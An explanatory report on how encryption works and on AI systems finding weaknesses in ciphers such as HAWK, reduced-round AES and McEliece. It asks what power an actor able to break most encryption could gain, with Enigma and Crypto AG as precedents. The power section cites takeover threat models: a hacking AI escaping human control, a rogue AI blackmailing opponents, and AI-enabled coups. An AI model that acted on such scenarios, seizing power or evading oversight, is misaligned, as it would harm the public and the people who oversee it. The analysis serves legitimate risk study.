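# AI systems that can break most encryption, and the power they would give whoever controls them

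## What protects data today, and what counts as breaking it?

Cryptography is the use of mathematics to keep data private and to show whether anyone has altered it. It protects bank logins, private messages, health records, software updates and military communications. Encryption, its best-known part, scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key (a string of digits) can read it. Cryptanalysis is the study of how to defeat these methods. Humans did this work for most of its history, but AI systems now do some of it. Anthropic (2026) announced in December, jointly with OpenAI, that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography now in use.

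A company, agency, state or person with an AI system that could defeat most data protection could read what others had tried to keep secret and perhaps impersonate them. How much of this a system makes possible depends on which protections it defeats. Even one bank login relies on several cryptographic methods, which do different jobs and rest on different mathematics.

### The key that both sides share

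When a customer types a password into a bank's website, the password crosses a wifi router, an internet provider and other networks on its way to the bank's server. Anyone who controls one of them could copy it. Symmetric encryption, in which both sides use the same secret key, hides the password on that trip. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Cryptography and Computer Security* (2026) illustrates the idea with a cipher that shifts each letter N places along the alphabet, so that with N = 2 an A becomes a C. The key is N, and an eavesdropper needs at most 25 guesses to find it.

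Real systems mostly use AES. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001), from the US agency that sets technical standards, specifies a cipher that encrypts data in blocks of 128 bits (a bit is a 0 or a 1). The cipher puts each block through 10 to 14 rounds of substitution, shuffling and mixing with the key, which is 128, 192 or 256 bits long.

Trying every key, known as brute force, is hopeless at these lengths. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine making a trillion guesses a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all, some 800 million times the age of the universe. On average it would find the right key halfway through, and even a million such machines would need trillions of years. The same machine could try every 56-bit key of DES, the US standard before AES, in 20 hours. Each added bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for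 the defender, as the cryptographer Bruce Schneier explains in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*. To defeat AES, someone would have to find a mathematical shortcut. NIST reviews the standard every five years and has committed to revising it if someone finds one.

### Agreeing on a key in the open

The customer and the bank need to share a key, though they have never met. Before the 1970s, there was no good way to do this. The recipient of a message from Germany's Enigma machine, for instance, needed a sheet of settings delivered beforehand. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two strangers to create a shared secret even while an eavesdropper listens to everything they send. *Inside the quest for unbreakable encryption* (Ornes, 2023) describes the procedure, which can be illustrated with small numbers.

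The customer's browser and the bank publicly agree on a prime number, say 23, and a base, say 5. The browser secretly picks 6, raises 5 to that power, divides the result by 23, and sends only the remainder, which is 8. The bank secretly picks 7 and in the same way sends 17. The browser then raises 17 to the power 6, and the bank raises 8 to the power 7. When they divide by 23, both get the remainder 12, which is their shared secret. The eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 17, and to get any further must work out which power of 5 leaves the remainder 8. This is called finding a discrete logarithm. It takes a moment when the prime is 23, but when the prime has several hundred digits, no publicly known method on an ordinary computer finishes in any useful time.

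Most websites and messaging apps have moved to elliptic-curve cryptography, which replaces the multiplication with a special rule for adding points on a curve. The eavesdropper sees a starting point and a finishing point and has to work out how many additions lie between them. This is also a discrete logarithm problem, but it is harder to solve at the same key size. A 256-bit elliptic-curve key therefore gives about as much protection as a 128-bit AES key, at least against published attacks.

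RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced in 1977, works differently. The bank multiplies two secret primes and publishes the product. If the primes are 7 and 11, the bank publishes 77, along with an exponent, 13. To send the number 5, the browser raises it to the power 13, divides by 77 and transmits the remainder, 26. The bank raises 26 to the power 37, divides by 77 again and gets a remainder of 5. The private key is 37, chosen so that 13 × 37 is one more than a multiple of (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), and anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can calculate it. RSA's security therefore depends on the difficulty of factoring, which means recovering the primes from their product.

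Bryan (2026), in *Is public-key encryption in danger of collapse?*, gives 95,477 as a slightly harder number to factor and estimates that the search would involve tens of thousands of candidates. That estimate is too high. One of the two factors must be below the square root, about 309, so trying 153 odd divisors is enough to find the factors, 307 and 311. But NIST recommends RSA numbers of at least 2,048 bits, or more than 600 digits, and at that size even methods much more efficient than trial division fail.

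These methods are all called public-key cryptography because each side can show part of its key to anyone. They are slow compared with AES, so in practice the two sides use them once, to agree on a symmetric key, and then encrypt the data with AES or a similar cipher.

### Making sure it is the bank

A shared secret doesn't protect a customer who shares it with an impostor. An attacker between the customer and the bank could agree on a different key with each and read everything they send. The bank uses a digital signature to prevent this.

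Signing a message starts with a hash, a short fixed-length fingerprint that a computer can calculate from a message of any length. Nobody should be able to find two messages with the same hash, or to work back from the hash to the message. The signer combines the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that signer and that the message hasn't changed since. To check which public key belongs to a bank, a browser uses a certificate, which is a statement linking the key to the bank's web address, signed by an organisation that the browser's maker trusts.

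Rescorla, in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the July 2026 edition of the standard behind the padlock in the browser, fixes the order of events:

1. The browser sends its half of the key exchange and the bank's server replies with the other half. Everything after this is encrypted.
2. The server sends its certificate, then a signature over the whole conversation so far, made with the private key that matches the certificate.
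3. Each side sends a checksum that depends on the shared key, so that any tampering with the earlier messages shows up.
4. The browser sends the password under symmetric encryption.

The encryption ends at the bank's server, where the password is readable. Apps such as Signal and WhatsApp instead use end-to-end encryption, in which the two phones agree on the key and the company's servers pass along data they cannot decrypt.

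The consequences of a failure depend on which step fails. An attacker who can defeat the key exchange can record the conversation, calculate the shared key and read the password. An attacker who can forge signatures can pose as the bank or pass off a malicious program as an official update, but forgery alone does not reveal past conversations between the real parties. A failure of AES would expose the data even if the other steps were secure.

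### Forward secrecy

Older versions of TLS let the browser choose the session key and send it encrypted with the bank's long-term RSA key. A thief who later stole that RSA key could read every past session that had been recorded. The current version has dropped this option. All its public-key exchanges give forward secrecy, which means that each session gets a fresh key and stealing a long-term key does not expose earlier sessions.

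*Signal Protocol and Post-Quantum Ratchets* (Connell and Schmidt, 2025) describes how Signal renews its keys within a single conversation. The two phones keep mixing new secrets into the old ones through a one-way process called a ratchet. An intruder who copies the current keys cannot use them to decrypt traffic recorded earlier, and loses access to later traffic once the phones have agreed on a new secret.

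Forward secrecy, however, protects against stolen keys much more than against an attacker who can solve the underlying mathematical problem. Such an attacker can calculate the secret from the recorded exchange. Fresh keys still increase the work required. Factoring one long-term RSA key used to unlock all of a server's recorded sessions, whereas an attacker on elliptic curves generally has to solve a new problem for each exchange. If each solution takes a lot of computation, reading everybody's traffic becomes much harder.

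### Quantum computers and the new standards

In 1994 Peter Shor, then at Bell Labs, found an algorithm that would let a quantum computer factor large numbers quickly. It turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 77, pick a number such as 12 and take the remainders of its successive powers after division by 77. They run 12, 67, 34, 23, 45, 1 and then start again, so the pattern has length 6. Halfway along, the third power leaves 34. Because the sixth power leaves 1, so does 34 × 34, which means that 77 divides 34² − 1, or 33 × 35. Neither 33 nor 35 is a multiple of 77, so each must share one prime with it: 11 and 7. (Some starting numbers fail, and then one picks another.)

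An ordinary computer can do every part of this quickly except find the length of the pattern, which is astronomically long for a 600-digit number. A quantum computer can work on a combination of a huge number of powers at once. Shor's algorithm makes the possibilities that do not fit the pattern cancel out, so that a measurement reveals the length. The same method finds discrete logarithms, including on elliptic curves. Longer keys help little because they increase the attacker's work only modestly. Quantum computers capable of this attack do not exist yet, and AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) judged in September that quantum computers did not yet pose a threat.

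The replacement, post-quantum cryptography, runs on ordinary phones and servers and relies on problems that no known quantum method solves efficiently. The main US standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The attacker is given a position slightly off the grid and must find the grid point it came from. In algebraic terms, the attacker must solve a large set of linear equations, each with a small random error added. This would be routine without the errors, but the usual methods magnify them until the answer is lost.

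| Job | Method | What an attacker has to do | Effect of a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scramble data | AES | Find a key among 2¹²⁸ or more | Cuts the guesses to roughly the square root; 256-bit keys make up for it |
| Agree on a key, or sign | RSA | Factor a large number | Defeats it |
| Agree on a key, or sign | Elliptic curves | Find a discrete logarithm on the curve | Defeats it |
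| Agree on a key, or sign | ML-KEM, ML-DSA | Solve a noisy lattice problem | No practical attack known |
| Fingerprint a message | Hash functions | Find two messages with the same hash | Minor |

Post-quantum methods send more data than elliptic-curve ones. An elliptic-curve exchange adds 32 bytes to a Signal message, while the version of ML-KEM that Signal uses needs more than 1,000 bytes in each direction. Cryptographers have also had less time to attack the newer methods, so Signal uses both kinds and mixes the resulting keys, so that an attacker has to defeat both. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports an official estimate that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic. The estimate does not cover signatures.

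Upgrading is urgent even before a suitable quantum computer exists because of a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". An eavesdropper can cheaply store encrypted traffic today and read it once the encryption can be broken by any method. The US National Security Agency (NSA) stated in a December 2026 release that adversaries are already doing this (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). The Stanford Emerging Technology Review considers it likely that Russia is. Both sources are well placed to judge, but neither statement comes with public evidence of who has stored what. Upgrading protects only what people send afterwards, so a message that must stay secret for twenty years has to be sent with encryption that will last that long.

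### Why nobody can prove that the problems are hard

Nobody has proved that factoring, discrete logarithms or lattice problems are hard to solve. Each seems to be a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to undo, but as Ornes explains, mathematicians have not proved that such functions exist. A proof would have to rule out every possible fast method, including those no one has thought of yet. A proof that factoring is hard would also settle P versus NP, the central question of complexity theory.

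In place of proof, cryptographers trust a system because repeated attempts to break it have failed. Anthropic and OpenAI describe this in their statement as the field's normal practice. The failures are evidence of security, but the strength of that evidence depends on the quality of the attempts. Based on the roughly 2,300 papers submitted to the field's main archive in 2025, AI Frontiers infers that a few thousand people actively research cryptography, with perhaps a few hundred working on any one branch of post-quantum cryptography.

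An encryption method can pass extensive testing and still be broken. SIKE, a post-quantum method from researchers at Amazon, Microsoft and several universities, had passed several rounds of NIST's tests when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, at KU Leuven in Belgium, broke it in 2022. Their attack defeated its strongest version in a few hours on an ordinary desktop computer. They found it while trying to generalise SIKE. The attack used extra information that SIKE gave away, so the broader mathematical problem behind SIKE may still be hard, and other methods based on that problem may still be secure.

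Bryan draws a broader warning about factoring from the history of prime numbers. For more than two thousand years, nobody had a fast, certain way to test whether a large number is prime, until Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found one in 2002. The parallel is weaker than it looks, because fast tests with a tiny chance of error had existed since the 1970s, and there is no comparable method for factoring. Still, no known theorem rules out a fast factoring method.

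There is more reason to trust symmetric encryption than public-key encryption, though neither has been proven secure. Designers can scramble data thoroughly in many ways, and if they distrust one, they can add more rounds of scrambling or lengthen the key. Public-key methods need a mathematical problem with enough structure to let two strangers work out the same secret from different information, and few such problems are known. Attackers can try to exploit that structure.

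### Four things called "breaking encryption"

News reports use the phrase for events that have little in common. The mildest is a theoretical break, an attack that works better than the designers intended but is still impractical. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger showed how to find a 128-bit AES key with about a quarter of the work of brute force. That would still take the trillion-a-second machine about 3 × 10¹⁸ years. As Schneier points out, cryptographers call an algorithm "broken" if it proves weaker than expected, whether or not any live system is in danger. Such a break matters because attacks tend to improve, but it doesn't expose anyone's data.

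A break is practical when someone has the resources to carry it out against systems in use, as Polish and then British codebreakers did against Enigma. A practical break of a widely used method puts everyone who uses it at risk, along with any of their traffic that others have stored, and the only fix is to replace the method. An attack that costs a million dollars a key is practical for reading a general's messages but not a whole country's. Near-universal access, meaning the ability to read most of what people have tried to protect, would require an attack cheap enough to repeat millions of times.

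Encryption can also fail because of a mistake in the program, even when the mathematics is sound. Schneier notes that the software, the hardware and the users each bring their own weaknesses. Between 2006 and 2008, because of a mistaken edit, the random-number generator in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, could produce only about 32,768 different keys of a given type and size. The keys were still the normal length, but an attacker could try all of them very quickly. A flaw in one implementation affects the users of that software, and each of them can fix it by installing an update and, in a case like Debian's, replacing their keys.

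The last route bypasses the encryption. An attacker who gets into the customer's laptop can read the password before the browser encrypts it, and one who gets into the bank's server can read it after decryption. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review expects attackers to turn to such methods whenever an intercepted message is too hard to decrypt. They often get in through a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, and sometimes with just a stolen password. Such an attack reaches only the devices the intruder enters, but moving from elliptic curves to post-quantum methods does not stop it.

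## Why would the power to read almost everything be dangerous in one actor's hands?

Suppose that a single actor, the holder, controlled an AI system that could defeat most data protection. The worry is that the holder would have more power over everyone else than any government or company has had before. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. AI systems can defeat most of the protection now in use.
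2. Defeating it opens most of the data that people have tried to protect.
3. The holder has this capability alone, and for long enough to use it.
4. Access to the data converts into power, meaning the ability to get one's way when others object.
5. The laws, institutions and rivals that usually restrain powerful actors do not restrain the holder.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance and treated them as independent would give the conclusion only about a 33% chance. The premises probably aren't independent, since an actor who gains a lot of power also becomes harder to restrain. This section examines only the fourth premise and assumes the others are true; later sections examine those.

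Access to valuable secrets does not always bring power, because a spy service can know exactly what a rival intends and have no way to prevent it.

### Where the argument comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what might follow if machines came to outthink people. He named six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world, including hacking. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, lists the uses of hacking as stealing hardware, money and infrastructure and escaping human control. Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so an AI that found security flaws somewhat faster than everyone else would not qualify.

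The AI acts for itself in Bostrom's scenario and in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which treats hacking mainly as a means to other things, such as stealing money or taking over automated infrastructure. But little in this reasoning requires the actor to be a machine. Sebastian Benthall, a critic of Bostrom, noted in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) that Bostrom's list of superpowers closely resembles his list of things an agent would want whatever its final goals. Those things include resources, which people also want.

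In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) focus on the danger from people rather than from AI itself. They worry that a few executives or officials could get exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill in hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion. They expect developers to keep the most dangerous capabilities from the public for safety reasons, and perhaps from most of their own staff. A chief executive could still demand unmonitored use for the sake of productivity, and a head of state could do so for the sake of national security. The danger comes from the gap between those with access and everyone else, because people with equal capabilities could keep each other in check. Their argument applies less to someone who can only break codes, because it assumes an AI with all these skills, far beyond the systems of early 2025.

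Two writers have since applied the worry to encryption. A commentary in AI Frontiers predicts that a general break of public-key methods would vastly increase government surveillance. It adds that intelligence agencies have tended to keep such discoveries secret, and that a government might swear to secrecy any company that made one. Komaitis (2026), in *Who Governs the People Who Can Break the Internet?*, is more concerned with the companies, arguing that everyone else already has to trust them to decide when to disclose a discovery, and that a single company choosing to withhold one would leave the rest of the world exposed. Both pieces discuss who would hold the capability and how secretly, but neither examines in much depth how the holder would turn it into power.

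### What the holder could do just by reading

Most simply, the actor could learn other people's plans and limits in advance. In a negotiation where the seller would accept 60 and the buyer would pay 100, they may settle near 80 if neither knows the other's limit. A buyer who has read the seller's instructions can offer 62 and wait, gaining 18 without threatening anybody, and the seller may never learn why the talks went badly. An opponent could also exploit the plans of an army or an election campaign, but how useful they are depends on what the opponent can already do. A navy that knows where submarines are waiting can steer its ships around them, while a software company can do little with the same information except sell it.

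A company would find it easier to use foreknowledge in the stock market. It could read draft accounts and merger talks, then buy or sell before the news came out. Most countries forbid this, but investigators usually build a case by linking the trader to an insider, and here there would be no insider. The main limit is the size of the trades, since very large ones move the price against the trader. A fund that never lost money would also attract attention.

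An actor who can read people's private messages can blackmail them by threatening to publish what they contain. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a rogue AI that gets into camera feeds and private messages to blackmail or manipulate its opponents. A human with the same access could do this to judges, legislators or regulators. Blackmailing many people would be risky, because any victim might talk. If each of 100 victims has a 99% chance of staying silent, the chance that all of them do is only 37%. A careful actor would probably blackmail only a few important people, or leak damaging material anonymously without threatening anyone.

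Reading people's messages would help a government suppress opposition at home. Messages show who organises the protests, who pays for them and who is wavering. They also show who has broken some minor rule, which gives the government a legal pretext to act. It would still need people to arrest, prosecute or sack its opponents. A state has staff for that, while a company would need the state's help or could only sack its own employees and cut off its own customers.

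### What takes forgery or control

Stealing money, unlike trading on secrets, requires acting inside someone else's system. A valid digital signature is enough to move bitcoin and most other cryptocurrencies, so anyone who could work out private keys from public ones could spend other people's coins. *The scariest AI news yet just broke* (Taylor, 2026), a commentary by a former chief of staff at the US Department of Homeland Security, predicts attacks on banks and digital currency once a way to break standard encryption becomes widely known.

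North Korea already supports itself partly through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, which *Superintelligence Strategy* notes have brought it billions. It did not need to break the underlying cryptography to do this. The money has helped a poor and isolated government but has not made it a great power. Stealing cryptocurrency by breaking its signature method would also be partly self-defeating, because coins that anyone might steal would soon be worth very little. An actor who wanted to keep the break secret would have to steal slowly.

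Forged signatures are more dangerous because they let the holder install software. A holder who could also get a fake update delivered could put its own program on millions of devices, so a mathematical break could lead to control over machines.

The holder could also impersonate people, for instance by sending a false order from a commander. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a group of officers hacks into an AI system that advises the whole military and has it tell everyone at once that a coup already has broad support. Coups often succeed by looking inevitable, so a convincing, well-timed lie might help the plotters as much as many additional soldiers would.

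The danger would not necessarily end once the public found out. AI Frontiers expects that if public-key encryption stopped working altogether, websites would depend on trusted intermediaries to hand out keys. These intermediaries could read their customers' messages and forge new ones, and a government could ask them to do so.

Disabling military or civil systems depends more on software flaws and less on codebreaking than the other routes do. Davidson and colleagues think hacking could one day be enough for a coup if armed forces come to rely on autonomous weapons that share vulnerabilities. The attacker would disable some weapons and take over others, and might not need to take over many, because small forces have carried out coups before. Sixty troops overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. However, Davidson and colleagues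 judged in 2025 that too few weapons were autonomous for this to work.

*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a forum post about Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, argues that a small group might not need overwhelming force if it could disrupt key digital infrastructure at the right moment. That could well help a coup already under way, but it wouldn't supply the people or machines to run the country afterward. The disruption would also be impossible to hide. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* argues that seizing power gets harder for AI systems once people have noticed and are trying to stop them, and the same applies to a human who controls such a system.

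### Enigma

Governments have twice spent long periods secretly reading much of what others believed they had encrypted. Both cases mainly involved reading, so they are a poor guide to the possible effects of forgery or control.

In the Second World War, the German armed forces encrypted much of their radio traffic with the Enigma machine. Polish mathematicians had first broken the military version in December 1932 and passed their methods to Britain and France in July 1939. From 1940, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read growing amounts of German traffic. By late 1943 they were decrypting about 84,000 Enigma messages a month.

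The clearest gain came at sea. U-boats reported their positions and received their orders by radio, so once the British could read the messages, they could route convoys around the U-boats. U-boats sank about 310,000 tons of shipping in June 1941 and less than 100,000 in July. Decrypts were only part of the reason, since the British had also begun to put more ships into convoys. In February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats switched to a machine with a fourth rotor, and Bletchley Park could not read their messages again until December. U-boats sank more than 1,000 ships that year, but the loss of decrypts was not the only cause, since many of those ships were sailing without escorts off the American coast.

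Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park and later led the official history of British wartime intelligence, judged that without the decrypts the war would have lasted at least two years longer, and possibly four. His estimate covers decrypts of other German ciphers as well as Enigma, and it is one historian's view of a hypothetical. He also rejected the idea that the decrypts won the war by themselves.

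Reading an enemy's messages has sometimes failed to prevent defeat or surprise. In May 1941 the British commander on Crete knew the outline of the German plan to invade by air, and Germany took the island anyway. In December 1944 German commanders prepared their Ardennes offensive under strict radio silence and took the Allies by surprise. Decrypts still contained clues, including rail movements and requests for reconnaissance flights, but Allied staffs misread them.

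The Allies also had to hide what they knew. Only a few cleared commanders saw the decrypts. Before attacking a Mediterranean supply convoy that decrypts had located, the British would usually send an aircraft to fly over it, so that the crews would think the aircraft had found them. These precautions took time and meant missing some opportunities, but they worked. The German navy investigated its losses several times and decided that Enigma was secure.

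### Crypto AG

After the war, American intelligence found a cheaper method: getting other governments to buy encryption machines whose messages it could already read. The machines came from Crypto AG, a Swiss company that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) is based on a classified CIA history and a parallel German one. The Daily Herald ran the same article as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*.

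The NSA designed the workings of Crypto's electronic machines, starting with a 1967 model. Their output looked random but repeated often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern, which at times reduced months of work to seconds. Friendly governments got secure versions. The CIA and its West German partner, the BND, bought the company for about $5.75 million. According to the Crypto Museum, each owned half from June 1970, and the CIA owned all of it from June 1994. Miller puts the number of customer countries at more than 120, while *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, puts it at over 60.

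Rigged Crypto machines let the company's owners read many governments' secret messages. At times in the 1980s, the machines accounted for roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that NSA codebreakers decoded. In 1978 the NSA read Egyptian President Anwar Sadat's messages to Cairo during the Camp David peace talks with Israel. In 1982, during the Falklands War, Washington gave Britain intelligence on Argentina's forces. According to Miller's article, US agencies could read 80 to 90% of Iran's communications, but would probably have read less than 10% if Iran had not used the rigged machines.

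The Soviet Union and China suspected Western involvement and never bought any, so the scheme gave no direct access to the messages of its owners' main rivals. American analysts did learn from what other countries said to Moscow and Beijing. Even good access didn't always help. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, President Carter kept asking the NSA how Iran's leaders were reacting to the latest American messages. Bobby Ray Inman, then the agency's director, recalled having an answer about 85% of the time, but the crisis still lasted 444 days.

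It is hard to say how much the scheme changed elsewhere. The CIA history calls it the intelligence coup of the century, but the CIA was judging its own work, and the documents contain little about what policymakers did with the intelligence. Dobson and colleagues believe it affected an untold number of Cold War events, but accept that some of the most important questions, such as how much the owners knew in advance about assassination plots, can't be answered without more records.

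Once again, using the intelligence risked revealing the source. In 1986, after a bomb killed three people at a West Berlin disco, President Reagan justified air strikes on Libya by describing messages between Tripoli and its embassy in East Berlin. Iran knew that Libya used the same machines and became suspicious. In 1992 it arrested a Crypto salesman, who knew nothing about the scheme, and held him for nine months. At least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended their contracts after the publicity. But exposure seems to have done less damage than feared, since Iran started buying again almost at once and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

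Protecting the secret may have done worse harm. Crypto's customers included South American military governments that were killing their opponents, and Miller raises the possibility that Washington sometimes kept quiet about atrocities to protect its access. The documents contain little about this.

The owners' choice of targets also suggests what a future holder might do. The Americans shocked their German partners by insisting on selling rigged machines to almost anyone they could deceive, including their NATO allies Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden later showed that Germany became a target too after it left the partnership. The NSA once intercepted Libyan messages indicating that President Carter's brother, Billy, was on Libya's payroll. Inman passed the matter to the Justice Department, but a less scrupulous director could have kept it for blackmail.

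### Would AI make secrets worth more?

Both histories support the common objection that intelligence rarely decides an outcome by itself. The Allies needed ships and armies as well as decrypts, and Carter needed something that Iran would accept. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a related objection to Bostrom by Ernest Davis, a computer scientist. Bostrom had assumed that a large gain in mental ability would bring a correspondingly large gain in power, and compared a supercomputer's advantage over people to a human's over a mouse. Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant's advantage over a mouse.

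Earlier holders of this power could use only a fraction of what they might have collected, because people had to read it. If a country's 50 million adults each write 1,000 words a day, reading everything would take more than 400,000 full-time readers, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. In 2025, cheap language models could already process text for around 15 cents per million words, or about $7,500 a day for the whole country. Davidson and colleagues similarly argue that states leave many of their legal powers partly unused for lack of staff, and that cheap AI labour would let a leader use them fully, including for wider surveillance and selective prosecution of opponents.

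This reply is strong when the holder wants to watch a whole population, but much weaker when governments spy on each other. US agencies intercepted more than 19,000 Iranian messages from Crypto machines during Iran's eight-year war with Iraq, or six or seven a day. A small team could read all of those, and more readers would not have freed the hostages in Tehran. AI might help more with failures like the one in the Ardennes, where the clues existed but nobody put them together. A system that compared every rail movement with every reconnaissance request might have predicted the attack. It might also have wrongly judged Germany too weak to attack, as the Allied staffs did.

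Even against a population, somebody has to act on what the readers find. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff in 1989 for some 16 million people, plus an even larger network of informers. It knew a great deal about the opposition, but the regime still collapsed that autumn, partly because the security forces did not open fire on the crowds in Leipzig. Faster reading would not have changed that. Davidson and colleagues are more worried about AI that also replaces the soldiers, police and officials who might refuse an order, because a leader could then act on what surveillance finds without needing anyone's consent.

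## How far have AI systems got in breaking encryption?

Nobody has publicly shown that AI systems can break most of the encryption now in use, which is the argument's first premise. The AI-assisted attacks that researchers published in 2026 are only theoretical, or they work only on reduced versions of standard methods or on methods and key sizes that nobody should be relying on. But Anthropic and OpenAI have found a weakness that they are keeping secret. It is probably in elliptic-curve cryptography, which most websites and messaging apps use, and it may matter more than everything published so far.

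### The case that AI could not do it

*Why AI Cannot Break Modern Encryption*, an article by a consultant on quantum security, sets out the sceptical view. Machine learning works by finding patterns, but without the key, a good cipher's output looks like random noise. A neural network also learns through small corrections that bring it closer to the right answer. AES gives no sign that a guess is close, because a key with one wrong bit produces gibberish just as a key with every bit wrong does. The article adds that AI runs on ordinary computers, so it faces the same mathematical limits as any other program.

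Researchers have spent years training neural networks to find patterns in encrypted data, but have succeeded only against toy or shortened ciphers. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) distinguishes this work from the newer practice of using a language model to study the encryption algorithm itself. The model reads the research literature, proposes a mathematical idea and writes programs to test it, much as a human cryptanalyst would. Making encrypted data look random doesn't prevent this kind of attack, because the algorithm is public.

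The argument about mathematical limits was always weaker, because nobody has proved that the problems behind encryption are too hard for any program to solve quickly. The article concedes that AI might help someone find a shortcut. Its argument depends on AI having produced no new algorithms in this area, but AI has now produced several.

### HAWK and seven rounds of AES

On 28 July Anthropic announced that its language model Claude Mythos Preview had found new attacks on two cryptographic methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the cost of each at about $100,000 in computing.

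The more damaging attack was on HAWK, a candidate for a new US standard for post-quantum signatures. HAWK's public key describes a regular grid of points in disguise, and the private key removes the disguise. Cryptographers had already proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of hidden symmetry, a way of moving the grid exactly onto itself, but did not know whether anyone could find one in HAWK. Mythos found one by combining two symmetries that specialists knew well, which lets an attacker work in a grid with far fewer dimensions.

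Several copies of the model worked on the problem together, and one rejected the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. Finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas.

HAWK's designers had offered a small version, HAWK-256, as a target for attackers. The attack cut the expected number of steps needed to recover its key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. For the two versions meant for real use, The Hacker News (2026) gives reductions from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸², so breaking either is still far from feasible. Doubling the key length would have restored the intended security but removed much of HAWK's appeal. No system in use depended on HAWK, and its designers withdrew it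 from the competition the next day.

The other attack was on only seven of the ten rounds of AES-128. Cryptographers study shortened ciphers to see how much safety margin the full version has. The best earlier attacks on seven rounds used an enormous precalculated table, and at one stage they had to try 256 possibilities for an unknown quantity. Mythos devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to guess. The fingerprint takes longer to calculate, but with some other savings the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than its predecessor. It still requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ (about 4 × 10³¹) messages chosen by the attacker, so nobody could carry it out even against the shortened cipher.

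Claude gave up at first, writing that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher. A researcher sent a few short messages insisting that it try something original, and Claude reached the main idea after three days. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the attack was correct.

Outside experts disagreed about how impressive this was. Saarinen records that Cong Ling, whose own team had been working on attacks against HAWK, wrote on NIST's mailing list that AI had "beaten humans at cryptanalysis". In Live Science's *AI found a weakness in one of the world's most studied encryption*, Roberta Faux of the security company Arqit said the HAWK attack was a competent combination of existing tools. Faux thinks only a few dozen people seriously examine any one post-quantum candidate, so outdoing them mostly shows how thin the review is. That makes the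 result less remarkable as mathematics but hardly more reassuring, because thousands of other ciphers have had less attention than HAWK, and a model could find overlooked weaknesses in them without being brilliant.

LEA, a cipher for small, low-power devices, may be an example. The best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Mythos found one that needs fewer than 2³⁰ (about a billion) messages and recovers a key in under an hour on a desktop computer. When Anthropic announced the attack, it had run it successfully but had not finished analysing it. The full 24-round cipher remains unbroken.

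### McEliece

McEliece encryption is older than most of the methods it might replace. The sender deliberately adds errors to a message, and only someone who knows a secret error-correcting code can remove them. The public key is a scrambled version of that code. Hemmert and Wiemers found a way to detect traces of the secret code in some public keys. Hemmert extended the method to recover private keys, but this involved a slow search.

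In August, *HOVER* (Saarinen, 2026) replaced the search with a much faster calculation, using a shortcut found with the help of a language model. The new method recovered the keys to five challenges set by the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Three took between three and seven minutes on a laptop, and the other two took several hours on a server.

This was less dramatic than the challenge names suggest. The hardest of the five is called TII-252 because crude guessing would take about 2²⁵² steps, but nobody would attack it that way. The method also depends on keys of a particular shape. Saarinen found no threat to Classic McEliece, the version adopted this year in an international standard.

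*Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem* (Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, presents a separate result: a method that can tell a McEliece public key from random data. Classic McEliece's security does not depend on the two looking alike, and whether anyone can turn the method into a way of reading messages is an open question.

### Longer RSA numbers

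In September two people broke the 2020 record for factoring RSA challenge numbers, which was 829 bits. Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, factored an 862-bit number on 3 September, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit one on 19 September. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that AI coding agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and ran it on idle machines. Sources disagree about whether Lu used AI. Scientific American wrote that he apparently had not, but noted conflicting accounts from Devin, Cognition's own agent.

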